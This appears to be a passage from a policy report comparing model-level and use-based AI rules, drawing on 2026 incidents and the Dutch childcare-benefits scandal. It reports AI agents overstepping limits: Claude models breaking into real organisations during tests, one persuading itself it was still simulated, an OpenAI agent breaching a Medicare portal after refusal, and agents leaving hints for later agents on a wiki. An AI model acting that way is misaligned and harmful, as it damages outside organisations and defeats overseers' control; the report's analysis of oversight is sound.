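OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

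Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines connected. The models could therefore get online without escaping from anything. The tests set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden data it had to retrieve. Neither company had checked the connections properly or watched the tests in real time, and the earliest incidents went unnoticed from April to July.

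Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
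- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the faulty connection, and a correct configuration would have prevented all three. It fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well, because the model carried on after identifying the victim as real.

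The models behaved differently in similar settings, which suggests that the model itself matters. The newest model behaved best, although it still broke into a real system before stopping. But each model faced a different scenario, and Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The models succeeded with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. A test of only the most advanced cyber abilities would have missed the important question of whether a model would stop when it reached somebody else's computer.

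### A question about medical spending

OpenAI found another intrusion when it reviewed its past training and test runs. This time, it had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, not to carry out a hacking exercise. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

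The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

Both OpenAI and the Australian government could have prevented the breach or caught it earlier. OpenAI could have given the agent stronger safeguards or monitored it as it worked. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI didn't tell the government until 10 September. The government had kept its statistics on an old system and hadn't detected the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that an official investigation would examine why.

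Improving the portal's security is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it would protect against human hackers as well as agents from any company. But an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle to get around can try many other websites, and the owners of the oldest ones may be the least able to fix them.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

A government can do far more damage with much simpler software. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications for childcare allowance its staff should check. The model was a small statistical system, and building it would have taken negligible computation compared with building a frontier language model.

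In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. One of the model's indicators of risk was whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff who reviewed high-risk applications received no explanation of why the model had selected each one.

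The consequences of a check were often far more severe than the mistake warranted. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share of the childcare bill, the tax authority could demand the full €10,000 back. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of families, and many fell deep into debt.

A Dutch parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. It blamed the tax authority's harsh enforcement, but also the ministers and legislators who had made the rules and the administrative courts that had upheld them for years. The government resigned the next month. In 2024 a wider parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy found that all three branches of the state had failed to protect people, and warned that such failures could happen again.

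A fairer model would have removed one source of discrimination but still sent some parents to officials who demanded full repayment. Investigators also suspected some families without using the model, because they distrusted the families' childcare agency. The official findings therefore fit the argument of Selbst and colleagues that a fair tool doesn't make the institution around it fair.

### Applying the four families of rule

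The table gives a judgment on whether a rule of each type could have covered these cases and prevented the harm, assuming that the rule requires real safeguards as well as paperwork and that the entity-based rule covers large AI developers.

| Case | Model-level rule | Capability-based rule | Use-based rule | Entity-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Probably applies if it covers unreleased models. Could prevent the harm by requiring secure isolation and monitoring | Applies if earlier tests have shown strong cyber abilities. Could help if safeguards begin before release | Doesn't apply, because no customer was using the system | Applies. Could prevent the harm by requiring monitoring of all tests and a halt after serious warnings |
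| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Probably applies. Could prevent the harm by requiring checks on internet access | May apply, but the models used basic methods. Could help if it requires secure testing | Doesn't apply, for the same reason | Applies. Could prevent the harm by requiring checks on testing partners too |
| The Medicare portal | Probably applies if it covers internal use. Could prevent the harm by requiring monitoring of agents | May apply, but a research task might not trigger cyber safeguards | Probably doesn't apply, because looking up statistics isn't a high-risk use | Applies. Could prevent the harm by requiring limits on internal agents |
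| Dutch childcare benefits | Doesn't apply, because the model was far too small | Doesn't apply, because the model had no dangerous capability | Applies. Could prevent the discriminatory scoring, but not the harsh repayment policy by itself | Doesn't apply, because the tax authority isn't a large AI developer |

The three agent incidents support the defenders' view of where the law should reach. None of them involved an employer, hospital or other deployer to regulate. Colorado's 2026 law wouldn't have applied either, because the agents weren't influencing a decision about anyone.

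Existing law may not fill the gap, although a16z would prefer to rely on it. Laws against computer break-ins usually require intent, and no human told the agents to attack these organisations. A victim might be able to sue the developer for negligence, but only after the attack.

The incidents give less support to the triggers that defenders have chosen. Training compute doesn't show whether a model will respect a refusal, and a capability test may not either. OpenAI's research prototype was dangerous partly because OpenAI had trained it to persist. A smaller but equally persistent model could also have exploited the weak passwords in Anthropic's incidents. Regulators would need evidence about how models tend to behave as well as what they can do.

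The timing of a rule's duties matters as much as its trigger. OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development didn't help, because it applied only to models rated Critical and the company gave no model that rating until September. The EU's rules exclude research prototypes, which may include the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it requires a summary of internal-use risks every three months, which wouldn't have stopped a test that went wrong in five days.

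Many of the failures were also institutional, as the critics would expect. Staff let a suspicious test continue, monitoring didn't cover the tests that needed it, and two companies misunderstood who had disconnected a machine. These failures support regulating the company more than regulating the model alone. A compute threshold could still identify which companies to regulate, as long as the rules also cover their staff, contractors and security practices.

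The Dutch case is much stronger evidence for use-based rules. Once it applies, the impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU's AI Act could reveal such a use of nationality before any parent received a repayment demand. But the Dutch authority was already breaking data-protection law, so another legal duty would help only if somebody enforced it. Fixing the repayment policy also required changes to benefits law and to how the courts interpreted it, and no AI rule would have made those changes.

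The critics have the better case if we judge by the damage so far. The Dutch scandal ruined many people's finances, while the companies and governments involved in the agent incidents have reported no deaths or injuries. But past damage doesn't reliably predict the risks from abilities that are growing quickly. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that agents can attack a real company as well as a simulated one, and the outcome could have been far worse if they had broken into a hospital's systems.

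No one can calculate from these cases how often agents break out. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach the same way. Other developers may have had similar incidents but not looked for them.

The two kinds of failure could also occur together. Suppose a tax authority used a frontier agent to investigate benefit claims. The agent might break into a bank's records after the bank refused it access, misread what it found and accuse a parent of fraud. Officials might then demand repayment without checking the evidence. Better training by the developer could prevent the break-in, but the parent would still need an official with the authority and time to question the accusation.

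## Which rules can be enforced and verified

A rule could have stopped OpenAI's agents or the Dutch tax authority only if somebody enforced it. Defenders of model-level rules base their strongest reply to the critics on enforcement. They argue that even if institutions' use of AI has caused most of the harm so far, a government can find the few places where companies train frontier models, but it can't watch everyone who uses one.

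### Four properties of computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of this reply. It compares compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and argues that four properties make compute easier to govern.

Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. The data centres that hold them can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and they need permits, cooling and a lot of electricity.

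Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can stop other people from using them. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but there is no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team.

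Finally, it depends on a few suppliers, such as TSMC and ASML.

Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate the use of AI too, but they give two reasons why this can't prevent the worst harms by itself. First, running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Copies can spread to many users, and criminals or foreign spies can steal a model that its developer never released. Second, a model used for a modest task can do damage far beyond it. A pathogen designed in one laboratory can spread anywhere, and a model can escape from a developer's tests before it has any customers. They wrote this two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test.

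### What an outsider can check

In the paper's example, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Each chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that speed, the cluster's daily total is:

20,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.9 × 10^23 operations

At that rate, the cluster would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about two weeks and California's threshold of 10^26 in just under five months. A building with 500 such chips would need almost 16 years to pass California's. An outsider who knows how much power a site uses can therefore conclude that the small building has not trained a frontier model by itself, but not that the large cluster has, because its owner may be using it to answer customers' queries or for work unrelated to AI.

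Other evidence can narrow the possibilities.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are, and roughly how much computing they could do | Whether they hold AI chips, and what those chips are doing. Some sites could be underground |
| A register of chip sales | Who holds how many advanced chips | What the owners do with them |
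| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | What the customer trained, and what developers do in their own data centres |
| Network traffic | Whether a cluster is probably training a model or serving users, since serving users needs constant internet traffic | What the model can do |
| Tamper-resistant logs from the chips | How much computation a training run used | Whether the result is dangerous |

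Most of these checks need new laws or new technology. An international register of chips would require manufacturers and resellers to report each transfer, and nobody had settled on a way to mark each chip cheaply without damaging it. Secret production would be less of a problem because advanced chip factories are so hard to build. In 2024, many technical methods for monitoring what chips do were still at an early stage.

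Collecting the information also creates dangers. A regulator's files on every large training run would be an obvious target for spies, and a government could misuse records of who computes what. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exclude small-scale computing. They would also limit controls on compute to risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs, which rules out using them against most ordinary discrimination.

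None of the evidence in the table shows whether a model can help with a nerve agent, whether an AI agent will stop when a website refuses it access, or whether a developer's staff respond to alarms. Even the compute figure mostly comes from the developer. In November 2026 three European groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained in an open letter that the EU's most demanding duties rest on what developers report about themselves. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those reports, including compute figures and test results. Compute may be easy to verify in principle, but a regulator still needs staff, access and legal powers to do it.

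### A few developers and a million users

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten US companies at the frontier. In mid-2026, 22 per cent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, which would be roughly 1.3 million of the country's about six million firms with employees. A regulator could assign one official to each frontier developer, but if it had to oversee every firm that uses AI, 1,000 inspectors would each be responsible for 1,300 firms.

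This comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of those firms, such as a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot, would never come under a rule for high-risk uses like deciding who gets a loan. Many employers that use AI to choose staff buy it from software companies, so a regulator could start with the sellers. But somebody would still have to check how recruiters use the software's rankings.

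### Detection, compulsion and harm

People who call a rule "enforceable" may have any of three questions in mind:

- Can anybody detect a breach?
- Can a government compel somebody to comply?
- Does compliance reduce harm?

If a law required every large data centre to have a blue roof, inspectors could check the roofs from satellite images and fine the few owners who disobeyed, but nobody would be safer. A law requiring recruiters to read each application with an open mind might reduce harm a great deal, but no inspector could tell whether they did. The defenders' reply is mainly about whether governments can detect violations and compel compliance. It shows that a government can govern compute, but not how much harm that would prevent.

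### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's annual sales.

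The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The article also describes requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. They had to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

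The Commission knew which companies to ask, as the defenders would expect, but it knew much less about what their models had done. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) in the Portuguese business newspaper ECO.

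One of these cases involved DseWiki, a German website that software developers edit together. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to store results and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI sent the Commission a report, but a spokesman would not say when it arrived.

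### Gaps in incident reporting

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

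The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no reporting deadline clearly applies when agents behave in ways nobody intended but do no measurable harm, as apparently happened at DseWiki. Such behaviour may be the best warning a regulator gets. The agents had been using DseWiki for two months when other agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

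The other gap concerns unreleased models. Article 55 applies once a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model it never released. Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some say the Act's research exemption covers testing. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI was required to report the break-in, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

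The Commission has not accepted that testing is outside its authority. According to a Euronews report that Constantin cites, OpenAI and Anthropic first gave it documents voluntarily, and it sent formal requests when it judged these insufficient. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

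The EU has so far shown that it can get answers from American companies, but not that it can discover an incident before the developer, the victim or a journalist does. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes Google's disclosure in September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test. That disclosure suggests that the problem goes beyond the two companies the Commission has questioned most closely.

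### The order that halted two Anthropic models

The US government stopped two models much faster. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

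This is the clearest evidence that a government can compel a frontier developer to act. Because one company controlled access to the models, one order was enough, and the government didn't have to find individual users.

The export controls directive to Anthropic is poor evidence that such orders make people safer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order. Outsiders therefore could not check what danger it was meant to prevent or whether 18 days without the models had prevented it. American customers lost access too, although the order was aimed at foreigners. The department relied on its powers over exports, so it did not need a frontier AI law or a compute threshold. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would at least have time limits and require a finding of catastrophic risk.

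### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has one of the longest records of enforcing a rule on the use of AI. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools audited for race and sex bias every year. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and found audit results from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or has decided that its recruiters rely on the tool too little for the law to apply.

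The city had official powers but did little better. New York State's comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency also handled complaints inconsistently and made few checks unprompted. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it accepted most of the auditors' recommendations.

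The state's auditors found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one, so at least some of the failure came from how the agency worked and not from the difficulty of regulating how AI is used. But the law also lets employers decide whether it covers them, which inspectors can't easily fix.

Full compliance might not help applicants much either. The law doesn't set a level of bias at which an employer must stop using a tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that it also leaves important choices to the auditor, including what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. If an audit finds that a tool recommends fewer women, the employer can publish the result and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might then use the result in a discrimination case.

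### Europe's postponed rules on uses

The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk uses before anyone could test how well they work. Rules for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts begin on 2 August 2028. According to the Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

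These reasons partly support the defenders. One office in Brussels can supervise the developers of general-purpose models, whereas the rules on uses depend on authorities in 27 countries. But the delay was also a political choice, and legislators could have given those authorities more money or an earlier deadline. Even in December 2027, the rules generally won't cover a hiring tool already on sale, for example, until its maker significantly changes its design.

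The table compares the four records.

| Rule | Detecting a breach | Compelling someone | Reducing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for the most capable models | Weak for incidents, some of which the Commission learned about from the press | Developers have answered formal requests, but the Commission had announced no fines by early December | Too early to tell |
| US export order on two Anthropic models | Easy once Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone | Anthropic complied the same day | Unknown, because the government had not published its order |
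| New York City's Local Law 144 | Weak, because employers judge whether the law covers them and the city missed possible breaches | The city has authority over local employers but made little use of it | Doubtful, because an employer can publish a poor result and keep the tool |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Untested until December 2027 | Untested until December 2027 | Untested until December 2027 |

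Model-level rules are better at compelling compliance. Neither approach has a good record of detecting problems, and there is no evidence yet that any of the four rules has reduced harm. The comparison is uneven because the EU had been enforcing its rules on models for four months, while New York had been enforcing its hiring law for more than three years.

### Why ease of measurement isn't enough

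Critics answer that being easy to measure doesn't make something important. A regulator could have known exactly how many operations OpenAI used to train its research model without knowing about the alerts that staff dismissed before the Hugging Face break-in. The software in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal would have looked harmless if judged by training compute. Agencies that spend their money where measurement is easiest may also never build the skills to check anything else, and weak enforcement of rules on how AI is used then becomes an argument for neglecting those rules further.

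Governments also enforce rules on how AI is used without monitoring every user. Suppose an employer can save $20,000 by ignoring a law, and inspectors catch one offender in 50. An employer who cares only about money will comply if the fine exceeds $1 million. If complaints from applicants and staff raise the chance of being caught to one in five, a fine of just over $100,000 is enough. Applicants can complain only if they know that software judged them, which is why civil-rights groups want employers to tell them. Tax authorities and workplace inspectors rely on the same reasoning about fines and the chance of being caught.

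Sector regulators and courts already deal with harmful uses. The Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax authority under privacy law, and the US agency that enforces job discrimination law can act against an employer that discriminates, whatever software the employer uses. In January 2026 the European Commission used a law on online platforms to open an investigation into X over sexual images made with its Grok tool.

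A newer example suggests that uses can have chokepoints too. On 2 December 2026, the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The same day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading, and individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission didn't have to find every user, because most people get apps through a few companies. It is unclear whether the ban will work, since people can also run such tools on their own computers.

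The critics' answer is convincing for hiring, credit and benefits, where victims survive to complain and a court can order a remedy. Even in these areas, enforcement can be slow. The Dutch regulator, for example, published its findings seven years after the tax authority began using its model. The critics' answer is much weaker for a chemical attack, which no fine can undo. Defenders can justify checks on developers by showing that some harms are like this, but they would have to show much more to justify leaving out rules on uses.

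### Open models and training abroad

Releasing a model's weights openly removes much of the advantage of regulating a few developers, because a developer ordered to disable the model can't disable copies that people have already downloaded. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy might need only a few dozen chips, too few for an outsider to notice from power use or satellite images.

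A regulator therefore has to act before a model's weights are published. Developers of models with systemic risk get no EU exemption for publishing the weights, and the EU's first requests for information also went to Chinese companies, according to the Arabic news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The EU can pressure a foreign developer mainly by restricting access to the European market. A company with no European customers or offices has little reason to pay a fine, and Europeans could probably still download its model.

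Governments can influence training abroad through export controls on chips and identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Neither measure affects chips that a country already has or learns to make. Developers may also find ways to spread one training run over many smaller sites, which would be harder to detect.

Countries could agree to limit or report large training runs, but each would want proof that the others complied. Sastry and colleagues compare this problem with arms control. During the Cold War, the United States came under pressure to build more missiles because of mistaken estimates of how many the Soviet Union had. Better evidence about data centres could prevent a similar mistake, but satellite images alone might make matters worse if a government assumed that every large building was being used to train a dangerous model.

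Rules on uses are easier to enforce than rules on models when a model comes from abroad or its weights are public. A New York City employer that ranks applicants with a downloaded Chinese model is still subject to the city's audit law and the federal ban on discrimination. But regulators won't know when a poisoner runs a downloaded model at home, so the authorities' best remaining chance to stop him may be when he tries to buy the chemicals.
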